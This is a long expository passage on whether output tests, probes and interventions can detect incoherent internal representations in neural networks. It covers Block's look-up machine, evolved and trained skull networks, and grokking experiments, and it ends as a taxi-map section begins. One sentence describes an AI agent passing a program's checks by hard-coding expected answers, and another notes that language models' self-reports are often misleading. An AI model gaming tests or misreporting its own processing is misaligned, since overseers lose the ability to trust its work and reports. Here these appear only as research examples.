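# Can behavioural tests reveal inconsistent internal representations in AI systems?

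## What outputs, probes and explanations can each show about a model

Most evaluation of artificial intelligence is behavioural, meaning that it scores the outputs a system gives for chosen inputs, without examining the system's internals. Examples include exams for language models and trials in which an AI agent has to repair a program or find a product in an online shop. A system can reach good answers through orderly or disorderly internal processing, and it can give a bad answer even when it contains the right information.

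Researchers with access to a model's weights can measure what happens between input and output. Researchers can also obtain an explanation of an answer after the model has produced it. These measurements and explanations do not always agree with the outputs or with each other. Engineers and philosophers dispute how much each kind of evidence can show, and in particular whether outputs alone can reveal unstable or incoherent internal representations.

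### Layers, activations and a lift

An artificial neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total. During training, a program adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs on a large collection of examples are close to the desired ones. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are very large networks that learn to predict text. Inputs unlike the training examples are called *out of distribution*, and a network that does well on familiar inputs may do badly on them.

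The numbers a layer computes while processing one input are its *activations*, or internal state. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the usual geometrical picture, in which each unit is an axis and the layer's activity is a point in the space those axes span.

A small hypothetical network tracks a lift in a building with floors numbered 0 (ground) to 5. Its input is a list of moves from the ground floor, using either the vocabulary "up" and "down" or the vocabulary "climb" and "descend". Its output is the floor where the lift ends. One middle layer has only two units, so its state can be plotted as a point. The point is at (2.0, 0.3) after "up, up", at (3.0, 0.3) after "up, up, up", and at (2.0, 1.7) after "climb, climb". The first coordinate matches the floor, and the second depends on the vocabulary.

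### Three kinds of evidence and a check on them

An output test of the lift network gives it lists of moves and compares its answers with the correct floors. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, point out that such tests work with any system, including one whose developer keeps the weights private, and allow comparison with human scores. Their weakness is that a right answer has many possible causes. The network may count moves, or it may have memorised the list in training. It may also use a shortcut, such as counting words, which works when every move is upward. Varying the lists rules out some of these possibilities. Failure is ambiguous too, because a network can have the underlying capacity (competence) and still perform badly on one occasion. For example, a network that tracks the lift perfectly will fail a test that requires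 the floor in Roman numerals if its training never included them.

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property off a model's activations. For the lift, the researcher runs the network on several hundred lists of moves, records the middle layer's state each time and labels each state with the true floor. The probe learns from some of these pairs and then labels the remaining states, without ever seeing the lists. If it does well, the layer carries information about the floor. Van Duijn and colleagues give two cautions. A powerful probe may learn to solve the task itself, a risk that researchers limit with control tasks. The network may also make no use of information that a probe can decode.

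Researchers have trained probes to separate statements labelled true from those labelled false. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, worry that a successful probe may have found either truth or what experts widely believe, because most true statements in such a collection are also widely believed by experts. Similarly, if every training list in the lift example contains only upward moves, the floor equals the length of the list, and a successful probe may have found either one.

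A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of why a system gave an output, produced afterwards by a method, a tool or the system itself. For the lift, it might be a coloured overlay that marks "down" as the most important word in the list, or a sentence output by the network, such as "I added the upward moves and subtracted the downward ones." An explanation is *faithful* if it matches the computation that produced the output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A network that had memorised every list could output the same sentence about adding and subtracting, and the arithmetic in it would be correct. Friedman and Duede note that language models' reports about their own processing are often misleading.

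Researchers can check all three kinds of evidence with an *intervention*, which means deliberately changing activations or weights to see how the output changes. *Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations. Adding (1.0, 0) to the state after "up, up" moves it from (2.0, 0.3) to (3.0, 0.3). If later layers use the first number as the floor, the answer changes from 2 to 3. *Activation patching* replaces activations in one run or model with those from another. A researcher can record the state after four upward moves, insert it while the network processes a single "up", and check whether the answer becomes 4. If the answer stays at 1, the probe found information that the answer does not depend on. That result also counts against the printed explanation and suggests that the network produced the correct scores in some other way.

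Van Duijn and colleagues sort evidence about models into three levels. Behavioural evidence comes from outputs. Representational evidence comes mainly from probes and concerns what information the activations encode. Mechanistic evidence concerns whether the model causally uses that information, which requires interventions to test. A post-hoc explanation is a claim about mechanism, not a fourth level of evidence, and it is weak without support from other evidence.

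The best-known case with evidence at all three levels is a small network that Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They did not give it the rules or show it a board. Its predicted moves were legal, probes recovered the position of the pieces from its activations, and when the researchers edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. The original probes were complex enough that they might have computed the board position themselves. Nanda and colleagues then showed that a simple linear probe can recover the position if it labels the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A researcher who had tried a linear probe with only black-and-white labels would have underestimated what the network encodes.

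### When a pattern of activations is a representation

Machine learning researchers often call any state between a model's input and output a representation. Philosophers require more, so information in a layer does not count as a representation on its own. The stricter sense matters here because calling a model's representations incoherent assumes that it has representations in the first place.

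Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, argues that an internal state gets its content from a relation to the world that the system uses to perform its task. This relation can be correlation, where a state occurs when a certain thing is present, or structural correspondence, where relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside. For example, cells in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation, respond to particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. This pattern of co-activation mirrors the layout of the terrain, and the rat's brain can use it to find the shortest way to food. In the lift network, the points for floors 0 to 5 lie in order along one axis, as the floors do in the building.

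An *internal representation* is a pattern of activations that carries information about something and is used by later computation. If the representation is structural, later computation has to use the structure itself. Correspondence alone is not enough, because some correspondence can almost always be found. Shea observes that the pebbles on a London parade ground already corresponded, under some mapping, to the towns and mountains of India before anyone surveyed the country. The surveyors produced a map whose distances people could readily use. Even an obvious correspondence can go unused. A honeybee's dance varies systematically with the direction of the nectar, but on the standard description each watching bee uses only the information that one dance carries by correlation, and computes nothing from the relation between dances.

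Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, divides the requirement into four conditions that together suffice for an internal state R to represent a feature z:

- R carries information about z.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances.
- R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

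The first condition has a standard measure, mutual information:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

Here H(z) is the average uncertainty about z, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. If all six floors are equally common, H(z) is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, and a state that identifies the floor carries all 2.6 bits. The other conditions make the test stricter, because something can be used without its information being used. As Yetman remarks, a street map can also soak up spilled milk, and someone who uses it only for that uses none of its information about streets.

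The two accounts differ on how closely representation is tied to success. For Shea, correct representation explains successful behaviour and misrepresentation explains failure. Yetman considers it a mistake to tie them too closely, because a traveller who consistently holds a good map the wrong way round will consistently get lost but still has a map. On Yetman's view, a network that gives wrong answers in a regular way may likewise represent the right ones. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also has criteria of information and use, and adds that a state must be able to misrepresent its subject. A lift network meets that condition if its state can be 3 while the lift is on floor 2.

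Williams warns that a correspondence may be a coincidence, or a by-product of some other structure that is the real explanation. For example, the text people write about colours has a structure that partly matches the colours themselves, so a language model's states could match the colours only because they match the text. Artiga (2026) goes further and argues that, on any interpretation of structural representation, it is unclear whether the concept can play the theoretical role recent writers give it.

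A *world model* is an internal representation of the states of an environment and the moves between them. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong sense of the term. In the weak sense, a network has a world model if a probe can decode the state of the world from its activations. In the strong sense, the representation must also be a single consistent whole and support generalisation to new situations, and the network must causally use it. They judge that most of the evidence for language models supports only the weak sense.

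### Four things called inconsistency

Writers apply the word "inconsistent" to at least four different conditions, and these differ in what they imply about outputs.

A *state shift* occurs when the internal state changes but the content doesn't. "Up, up" and "climb, climb" both put the lift on floor 2, but the middle layer's state is (2.0, 0.3) for the first and (2.0, 1.7) for the second. If later layers use the second number to compute the floor, answers may change with the wording. If they don't, the floor they give is the same, and the shift may even be useful, for instance to a network that must reply in the user's own vocabulary. The distance between the two points doesn't show whether later layers use the second number this way.

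A *split concept* is one that a model handles with several separate mechanisms. Suppose the lift network has one counter for "up" and "down" and an unconnected one for "climb" and "descend". It gets every list in a single vocabulary right, but it might answer 1 for a mixed list such as "up, climb", which would reveal the split. If a later layer adds the two counters together, however, the outputs match those of a single counter on every list. A split concept therefore doesn't imply a difference in outputs either, though it may leave more room for errors out of distribution. Researchers have found this sort of contrast in two networks that draw the same picture of a skull.

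The disorderly extreme is called *fractured entangled representation* (FER), in which one concept is split across separate mechanisms and unrelated concepts interfere with each other. Its opposite is *unified factored representation* (UFR), in which each concept has one mechanism and independent concepts are kept separate. Interference also has a more ordinary source, *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. If the two-unit layer also had to record whether the lift's doors were open, steering its representation of the floor would probably disturb its representation of the doors. That overlap alone does not mean that the network has two mechanisms for the floor.

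A model has a *readout gap* when its answer differs from what it represents. The *readout* is the computation that turns the representation into the answer. If the internal state stands at 3.0 after three upward moves and the network answers 2, perhaps because low floors were more common in training, the representation is right and the readout is wrong. A test with an answer key will register this error but cannot show where it arose, since a network that does not represent the floor at all can make the same mistake. The readout can also compensate for a faulty internal state, and then the score does not reveal the fault.

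The remaining condition is an *incoherent world model*, which treats one state of the world as several. Five upward moves take the lift to the top floor, and so does the list "up, up, down, up, up, up, up", so the same moves are possible after either list. If a version of the network that predicts possible moves permits "up" after one list but not the other, it treats the top floor as two places. This is an inconsistency in outputs by definition, so a behavioural test can in principle find it. The test has to check which moves the network predicts can come next, and compare histories that end in the same state. The network may score perfectly on a test that covers only the current floor. If the network merely stores the top floor in two internal forms that permit exactly the same moves, that is a state shift, which an output test cannot detect.

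### Block's machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, makes the classic argument that identical behaviour can hide different processing. Block considers what follows if intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour. He imagines a large team of programmers listing every one in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by writing down what a particular person would say, and storing the list in a machine. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each reply, it narrows the selection to conversations that match everything so far and does the same again.

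Such a machine would pass any hour-long test, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". All the intelligence in its replies comes from the programmers. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a view he calls psychologism. He accepts that Martians whose mechanisms are quite different from ours could be fully intelligent. He claims only that at least one kind of mechanism rules out intelligence.

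A version of this machine could do the lift network's task. Using only the words "up" and "down", there are 2,046 lists of one to ten moves, and a table of the valid ones with their final floors would match a perfect counter on every list of that length. An intervention would distinguish the two, because the counter uses one internal quantity for every list that ends on floor 3. Changing that quantity alters the answers for all those lists, while changing an entry in the table alters only one answer.

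An obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. Block uses an estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A conversation of a hundred sentences then allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is disputing a claim about what intelligence is. That answer is less useful for assessing an actual network, whose size is limited. At forty moves the lift table would need up to two trillion entries, so tests on long random lists can rule out a complete table in any network of modest size, but the network could still use two counters whose results a later layer adds together.

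Defenders of a behavioural definition of intelligence have other replies. Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that a robot that behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker would deserve the same credit for understanding as a human, even if its mechanisms were entirely different. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, are often inclined to say something similar. If a valued colleague turned out to have bizarre internal workings, they would see no reason to stop calling the colleague intelligent, because internal differences that affect neither actual nor potential behaviour are irrelevant to intelligence. A separate article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processes. Researchers in artificial intelligence could also amend the definition so that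 intelligence means responding sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. Block regards this as giving up the behavioural definition, since it places a condition on internal processing.

### The dispute over the right instrument

Those who think that one must look inside a system need not rely on Block's verdict on intelligence, only on the point that a system's outputs do not settle which mechanism produced them. Shea makes this point about any system that turns inputs into outputs. A look-up table could produce the mapping, and usually several other procedures could too, but the system in fact uses one of them. Knowing which one lets us predict which errors will occur together. For example, if a system computes an object's motion by first registering the colour of small surface patches, a mistake about colour will tend to cause a mistake about motion, but if the system runs only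 forwards, a mistake about motion will not cause one about colour.

*Position*, a conference paper on AI agents (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026), starts from the related observation that agents can get the same score with different strategies, and recommends better behavioural tests. For example, two agents may both repair a program so that it passes its checks, one by writing in the expected answers for the failing cases and the other by correcting the underlying fault. In the paper's notation, M(π) is the score of an agent with policy π, and φ(π) is a property that an evaluator cares about, such as robustness or strategy. If M(π_A) = M(π_B) while φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B), the score does not identify the property. A behavioural test supplies a further measure B, derived from the agent's sequence of actions, that differs whenever φ differs. For a lift network whose two counters fail to combine, mixed-vocabulary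 lists would be such a test. No such B exists for two networks that act alike in every circumstance, but Cherep and colleagues are concerned with behavioural properties. They describe work on internal mechanisms as complementary, and add that its findings are hard to translate into descriptions that hold across environments.

Friedman and Duede argue that internal findings have no clear meaning unless they are tied to behaviour. They consider whether a language model believes a statement or merely accepts it, treating it as good enough to act on for present purposes. Either state would guide outputs, and a probe could succeed equally well with either. Philosophers tell them apart by varying the practical stakes and the evidence, since acceptance shifts with the stakes and belief should not. Borrowing a comparison from neuroscience, Friedman and Duede note that nobody would discover flight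 by studying an ostrich feather, and that a feather's function becomes clear only to someone who has watched birds fly. They ask for *severe tests*, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false, and want them run across many kinds of conversation, tools and accumulated context. They accept that a result from one context may not carry over to another.

Van Duijn and colleagues want the kinds of evidence combined. They rate support for a claimed capacity as high when the behaviour is robust under perturbation, the model represents the relevant variables internally, and it causally uses those representations. Few claims meet that standard at present. Interventions require access to the weights, which confines most of the work to small models and narrow tasks. Developers carry out such studies on their own large models, but outsiders cannot easily repeat them.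 The textbook's survey covers linguistic understanding, world models, theory of mind, self-knowledge and consciousness, and most of the evidence on each topic is behavioural. For language models acting as agents, the survey lists no mechanistic evidence.

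## Two networks that draw the same skull in different ways

Block's machine was imaginary, but real networks can also produce the same outputs while differing inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compare two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Visitors to a website bred one network by choosing pictures they liked, and the researchers trained the other to copy that network's picture. The paper, revised in October 2026, disputes what they call representational optimism, the assumption that a network with better performance must also have better internal representations.

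### A picture that shows every output

Both networks are *compositional pattern-producing networks*, which turn a pixel's position into a colour. The inputs are the pixel's coordinates x and y (each between −1 and 1), its scaled distance from the centre, d = 1.4√(x² + y²), and a constant 1. The outputs are hue, saturation and brightness. To draw a picture, a program runs the network once for each pixel, so a 256 by 256 picture takes 65,536 runs.

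The finished picture shows the network's output for every input in the frame at that resolution. A language model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to show its behaviour this way. Kumar and colleagues therefore compare a whole picture to everything a language model might output, not to one of its answers.

Researchers can plot the hidden neurons, the units between input and output, in the same way. Each neuron computes one number per pixel, and colouring every pixel by that number gives the neuron's *activation map*. A neuron that computes the cosine of x has the same value at x and −x, so its map is symmetrical. If later neurons get horizontal position only from this one, everything they draw is symmetrical too. A network can encode symmetry once, early on, and reuse it for every feature of a face.

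### Breeding one skull and training the other

The evolved skull comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. An algorithm called NEAT then produced the next generation by changing weights and occasionally adding a neuron or a connection, so the networks started small and grew. The site set no target, and users could publish a result for others to continue from. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical between the 20th and the 36th step of its lineage, and a rough face with eyes and a mouth appeared before anything that looked like a skull.

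To make the copy, Kumar and colleagues first rewrote the irregularly wired evolved network as a stack of ordinary layers that does exactly the same computation. They then gave a network of the same shape random weights and trained it by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce an error. The error was the average squared difference between the copy's colours and the skull's. After 100,000 steps, the two pictures looked the same.

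The rewriting was necessary because, in three attempts to train the original irregular wiring, training stopped improving while the pictures were still poor. It also makes the comparison tighter, because the two networks have the same layers and the same activation functions (the fixed function each unit applies to its total) and differ only in their weights. An orderly set of weights exists for this architecture, since the evolved network has one.

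### The two networks neuron by neuron

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists to the end. Separate neurons correspond to the overall outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct activation maps, and the remaining neurons just carry a value forward to a later layer.

The trained copy has far more distinct maps than that. Many contain high-frequency patterns that look little like a skull, and none of its 12 hidden layers represents the face as symmetrical. The symmetry appears only in the output, so the network computes the left and right halves differently and the results happen to match.

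Kumar and colleagues introduced the term fractured entangled representation (FER) for the kind of organisation found in the copy, which computes the two sides of the face separately and lets features that should be independent affect one another. They regard the evolved skull as close to a unified factored representation (UFR). A compact encoding is not necessarily a UFR, because the shortest possible description of a skull might have no separate control for the jaw, making it unified but not well factored. The paper defines both terms in words and gives no score for how much FER a network has.

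The evidence that the difference is more than cosmetic comes from *weight sweeps*, in which the researchers vary one weight, leave the others alone and redraw the picture at each value. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another closes an eye. The result is still a skull, and usually symmetrical. Sweeps of the trained copy distort the picture in ways that don't match any feature of a face, and they almost always break the symmetry.

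A butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder showed the same contrast. In the evolved apple, one weight changes the stem's angle and little else. In the trained apple, a weight that changes the size of the fruit also alters the stem, and the stem's colour changes along with the background.

### Could the disorder be an artefact?

Kumar and colleagues say the sweeps they chose for the paper show each network at its best and are broadly representative, and they have put every sweep online. They also say that changing any weight in the trained skull has a similarly meaningless effect. Still, people judged by eye which effects were meaningful.

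Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), none of whom were among the original researchers, automated that judgement in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They alter every non-zero weight and have a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, compare the pictures before and after. They tell it to ignore noise and slight colour shifts and to report whether a part has appeared, vanished or changed shape. This removes the hand-picking, but a "yes" does not distinguish an orderly change from damage, because a closed eye and a shattered jaw are both changes of shape.

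The copy might also have an order that does not line up with single neurons. In the lift network, for example, the floor could have been encoded along a diagonal of the two-unit plane, so that neither unit's activity matched it. Kumar and colleagues tested for this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The copy's activation maps for those directions were slightly more orderly than its single-neuron maps, but still much less orderly than the evolved network's. They also repeated the sweeps in random directions, changing a whole column of a layer's weights at once. This should have spoiled the evolved network's order if that order depended on looking along the right axes, but its skull still changed in recognisable ways, and the copy's skull still broke apart. These checks address rotations of the axes. The copy could still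 contain a more complicated code, but only one that has no visible effect on how the picture responds to changes.

The networks also mix unusual activation functions, such as sines and bell curves. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained ordinary networks in which every hidden unit uses ReLU, a common function that outputs zero for negative totals and leaves positive ones unchanged. Their activation maps contained skull shapes overlaid with erratic fine patterns that cancelled out by the final layer, so the disorder does not come from the mixture of functions.

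The networks' different histories are harder to discount. A weight sweep closely resembles a mutation, and Picbreeder users saw mutants at every generation. A network whose offspring were mostly ruined would have left few descendants. The evolved skull therefore probably owes some of its good behaviour under sweeps to selection for that property, whereas nothing in the copy's training rewarded it. Kumar and colleagues see this capacity for useful variation as part of what makes the representation good, and cite Huizinga and colleagues' earlier finding that it is common in Picbreeder networks. But this difference in selection means the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradient descent.

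### Why one network came out orderly

Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery is the main reason for the difference. Picbreeder's users found symmetry first and built a face on it, while gradient descent fitted the finished skull from the start and learned its two sides separately. They suspect that the absence of a target matters more than the NEAT algorithm. In 2011 Woolley and Stanley ran NEAT without human users and gave it Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals, though size is only weak evidence of fracture.

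Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt Picbreeder with AI agents in place of people. Kumar also worked on this study. Ten vision-language agents worked in parallel on a shared archive. In each session an agent either branched from an archived picture or started afresh, chose parents from 15 pictures over 20 generations, and published one result. The study is mainly about creativity. It compares the agents' archives with 9,758 pictures people published on the original site between 2008 and about 2016, and the human collection did better on most measures. The agents made smaller leaps and published many near-duplicates.

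An appendix examines the network behind one skull that the agents evolved. The researchers added values between −1 and 1 to each weight in turn and displayed the weights that changed the picture most, which left less room for choosing flattering examples. The pictures changed fairly smoothly and mostly still looked like skulls, but no weight cleanly controlled one feature, such as opening the mouth. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a summary by Sakana AI, the Tokyo company where several of the researchers work, describes this skull as less fractured than the trained copy but less cleanly separated into features than the one people evolved.

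That is suggestive, but it is only one skull, and it is cruder than the original. Earle and colleagues point out that NEAT produced it, while the trained network had a fixed architecture. They also compared it with a trained copy of the human skull rather than a trained copy of the agents' own. The agents had something of an objective, too, since they were instructed to evolve images resembling familiar objects. Mutation and gradual growth could explain the result as well as open-ended search could.

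Do and colleagues obtained orderly skull networks through gradient descent, which counts against the idea that only an evolutionary process can produce them. They trained a network, removed connections that nearly duplicated others, and trained it again. Symmetrical, reusable parts emerged with 12 layers but not with 11 or 13. Three established pruning methods that left roughly the same number of connections, about 1,400, did not produce this order, so sparseness alone is not the cause. The result also depended on the training algorithm.

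The paper's explanation is that each extra unit of width or depth adds many more disorderly ways to draw a picture than orderly ones, so training from random weights will usually end in a disorderly one. The mathematics behind this is less convincing than the pictures, because one step requires nearly all solutions to be orderly at the most favourable size, but the paper's predicted share of orderly solutions for a task with three parts is about 0.26 per cent.

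Training a network to draw only one picture may do little to make its internal representation well organised. Kumar and colleagues accept this, and suggest training a network on two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it eventually switches to a unified representation. Do and colleagues trained a single network on the skull, the butterfly and the apple together, and their pruning method produced no orderly structure. This is discouraging, but three unrelated pictures have much less in common than many skulls would.

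### What a test of outputs would miss

An evaluator who can only request pixel colours cannot tell which skull the orderly network drew. Training leaves a small error, so a close comparison might find slightly different shades, but those differences would not reveal how either network is organised. In the lift example, mixed-vocabulary lists could expose a pair of separate counters because nobody had tried them yet, but the skull has no untried inputs inside the frame. Coordinates beyond the edge would be out of distribution, and training did not constrain the copy's outputs there.

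*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states the problem generally, saying that two representations can be equivalent under observation but differ under intervention. Weight sweeps are interventions, and they immediately distinguish the two networks that draw the skull.

Further training is also a long series of weight changes, so Kumar and colleagues predict that it will distinguish the two networks too. Suppose both networks must learn to draw a skull with its mouth open. In the evolved network, changing a single weight produces most of the required change. In the copy, many weights would have to change together, and the two sides of the jaw would need separate corrections. If the prediction is right, an evaluator could detect FER from outputs after all, by counting how many steps or examples each network needs to learn something new. The paper argues for this prediction but doesn't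 test it. Two of its authors, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, have a forthcoming technical report titled *Unified factored representations resist catastrophic forgetting*. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a network learns new ones.

If a network's outputs are right, its internal order doesn't seem to matter as long as nobody retrains it and it only receives inputs somebody has already checked. Kumar and colleagues are concerned with what happens beyond those conditions, where they expect FER to cause poorer generalisation, less creativity and less efficient learning. Similarly, two students may get the same perfect score in a mathematics olympiad, but only one may go on to do original work. Language models are trained further and receive unchecked inputs, so the question matters in practice for them, although whether they have much FER is a separate question.

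### Evidence from language models

The best-known example comes from GPT-3, an early large language model. Asked to total 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. For 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it was wrong in all three, with answers such as 10. Kumar and colleagues call this clear evidence that the model used different algorithms for different objects. The six trials show that the answer depended on the kind of object, but they don't establish that the algorithms differed, because a single counting mechanism with a poor readout for animals would have produced the same errors.

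GPT-4 adds up every kind of object correctly. Kumar and colleagues note that its counting may have become unified, or more training data may have covered the gaps without removing the fracture. The two skull networks prove that the second is possible. However, if a failure is evidence for FER, a success must be at least weak evidence against it. If the hypothesis is compatible with every correct answer, it has to be tested with something other than the model's answers.

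Their later behavioural examples have similar weaknesses. In April 2025 GPT-4o could replace the 1st, 3rd, 5th and 7th numbers in a list, but it failed when the items were the words of a sentence. After changing "I" to "you" or "we", it also changed "am", which it should have left alone. The researchers regard these as the same task, but only the sentence has grammar. The image generator released with GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but not an ape's. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Dong and colleagues that GPT-5 follows instructions 18.3 per cent less well after changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning. Each of these output failures can have several internal causes.

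Studies of mechanisms provide more relevant evidence. Researchers found that the Othello network updated its internal board with many narrow rules, such as one that applies only when B4 and C4 are both occupied and a player has just moved to A4. Others found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, each valid for a certain range of numbers. Anthropic's model Claude added 36 and 59 partly by using a rough rule that a number near 40 plus a number near 50 is about 92. These are plausible cases of fracture, although they concern narrow tasks and mostly small or older models.

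Entanglement needs more care, because some interference is unavoidable. Kumar and colleagues suggest that superposition is probably a consequence of FER, but it also arises from a simple shortage of space. Do and colleagues set out the relevant bound. If a layer with d dimensions stores r features, each as a direction of length 1, the average squared overlap I between two of them satisfies

I ≥ (r − d) / (d(r − 1)) whenever r > d.

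For three features in the lift network's two-unit layer, the minimum is 1/4, reached when their directions are 120 degrees apart.

There is also evidence of good organisation. Sheppard and colleagues point to studies in which language models' activations for counting, days of the week and colours lie on smooth, regular curves and surfaces. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) examines how transformers, the type of network behind most language models, represent situations made up of independent parts. For three parts with four possible states each, a full table of joint probabilities has 64 entries. If the parts are independent, nine numbers are enough, three for each part, and each part can have its own set of perpendicular directions. A network that uses this compact form is factored, but it might still be fractured if several mechanisms each kept a separate copy of the same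 part.

Sheppard and colleagues suggest that the evidence may be mixed because the amount of training data varies by topic, so that representations of common topics are close to UFR and those of rare topics are closer to FER. Kumar and colleagues likewise expect the most fracture at the frontiers of knowledge, where data is scarce. Neither group tests this by measuring FER in a large model, and none of the findings above comes from sweeping a large model's weights. It is not known how much FER current language models contain.

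### Training a network to have regular activations

Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the skull paper, proposed a remedy in November 2026. They train the main network together with a *unified factored organizer* (UFO), which in their experiments is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and is trained to rebuild it. Regular patterns are easier to rebuild from a few numbers than irregular ones. For a picture, the autoencoder may have to rebuild all 65,536 values of a neuron's activation map from two numbers and a label giving the neuron's layer and activation function.

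The main network's training then minimises

L = L_task + λ · L_aux, with L_aux = (1/Kn) Σₖ ‖r̂ₖ − rₖ‖².

L_task is the ordinary error, such as the difference between the picture and its target. Each rₖ is a list of n activations, r̂ₖ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and there are K such lists. L_aux is the average squared error of reconstruction, and λ sets its weight. Rescaling each list to mean 0 and variance 1 before the comparison prevents the main network from reducing L_aux by making its activations tiny. The factor λ starts at zero and rises gradually so that the network can begin to fit the data first.

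The autoencoder learns at the same time, so it could simply get better at reconstructing irregular patterns. To prevent this, the researchers update it only on the activations it already reconstructs best, so the main network has to make the others more regular. Each list holds either one component's activations across many inputs or, in a more scalable version, a whole layer's activations for one input.

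On the Picbreeder butterfly, ordinary gradient descent again produced irregular, asymmetrical maps. Networks trained with either version of the method had more symmetrical maps and still drew the butterfly, though they blurred its small body slightly. Results varied with the random starting weights, and the published pictures show successful runs. Regular maps also don't guarantee a UFR. One of the networks has many redundant neurons with similar maps, whereas a unified representation should encode each regularity once. The comparison is based on how the maps look, so it does not show that these networks would behave like the evolved butterfly network in a weight sweep.

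The numerical results concern *grokking*, in which a network first fits its training examples and only much later becomes accurate on examples it has not seen. The task was division modulo 97, where x/y is the whole number z from 0 to 96 for which z × y and x leave the same remainder after division by 97. So 1/2 is 49, because 49 × 2 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems and recorded the step at which it first got at least 99 per cent of the other half right. They applied the autoencoder either to ordinary neurons or to attention weights, which set how much one position in the sequence draws on another.

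They ran every condition from eight random starts, with and without weight decay, a common technique that pushes weights towards smaller values and is known to speed up grokking. The table gives the median number of steps, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

| Training method | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder | 98,000 (8 of 8) | 1,255,000 (8 of 8) |
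| One attention link across inputs | 8,000 (8 of 8) | 11,000 (6 of 8) |
| One neuron across inputs | 48,000 (7 of 8) | no median (1 of 8) |
| A layer's attention for one input | 13,000 (8 of 8) | 16,000 (8 of 8) |
| A layer's neurons for one input | 31,000 (8 of 8) | 66,000 (8 of 8) |

The best case is about 12 times faster with weight decay and 114 times faster without it, although two of the eight runs behind the second figure never generalised. These speedups are measured in steps, and each step takes more computation because of the autoencoder. The researchers tuned the autoencoder's settings by trial and error. They chose a weight decay that made the baseline generalise reliably at around 100,000 steps, and a baseline tuned for speed might have narrowed the gap.

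Even so, the effect is large, and it supports the claim that pressure towards regular activations helps a network find a general rule sooner. It is weaker evidence about FER, because the networks differ in their outputs as well as their internal representations. At step 10,000, a typical network trained with the best method has generalised and a typical baseline network has not, whereas in the skull experiment the outputs matched. The baseline also develops regular activations by the time it generalises, without any autoencoder, which suggests that ordinary gradient descent can remove the disorder if training goes on long enough.

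Part of the speed-up may come from limiting the number of dimensions a network uses, which is a simpler explanation than a move from FER to UFR. An autoencoder with fixed random weights, which cannot have learned anything about good representations, still made training two to three times faster in the layer-based version. Sheppard and colleagues also cite a method by Maksim Kazanskii that penalises activations outside a few main directions and roughly doubles the speed of grokking in transformers. But the selective autoencoder beat its fixed and non-selective counterparts in every matched comparison with weight decay, so what it learns seems to add something. Connecting that benefit to FER would require counting the mechanisms in the finished transformers, and researchers still disagree about which mechanism networks learn even for modular addition.

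## A model trained on taxi routes: whether its map of Manhattan is incoherent

In the skull experiment, a disorderly network produced matching pictures. A set of models that give taxi directions poses the opposite problem, because their outputs looked disorderly. In 2024 researchers concluded that the models had incoherent maps of Manhattan. Two years later another group examined the best of these models and found an accurate map inside it, along with a mechanism that sometimes loses track of the taxi's position on that map.

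### Learning Manhattan from directions

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, began with records of New York taxi rides from early 2014. They matched each ride's pick-up and drop-off points to a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 links. They then generated a route from the pick-up point to the drop-off point. Each training example gives the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions such as "N, NE, E", followed by an end marker. It contains no map or coordinates.

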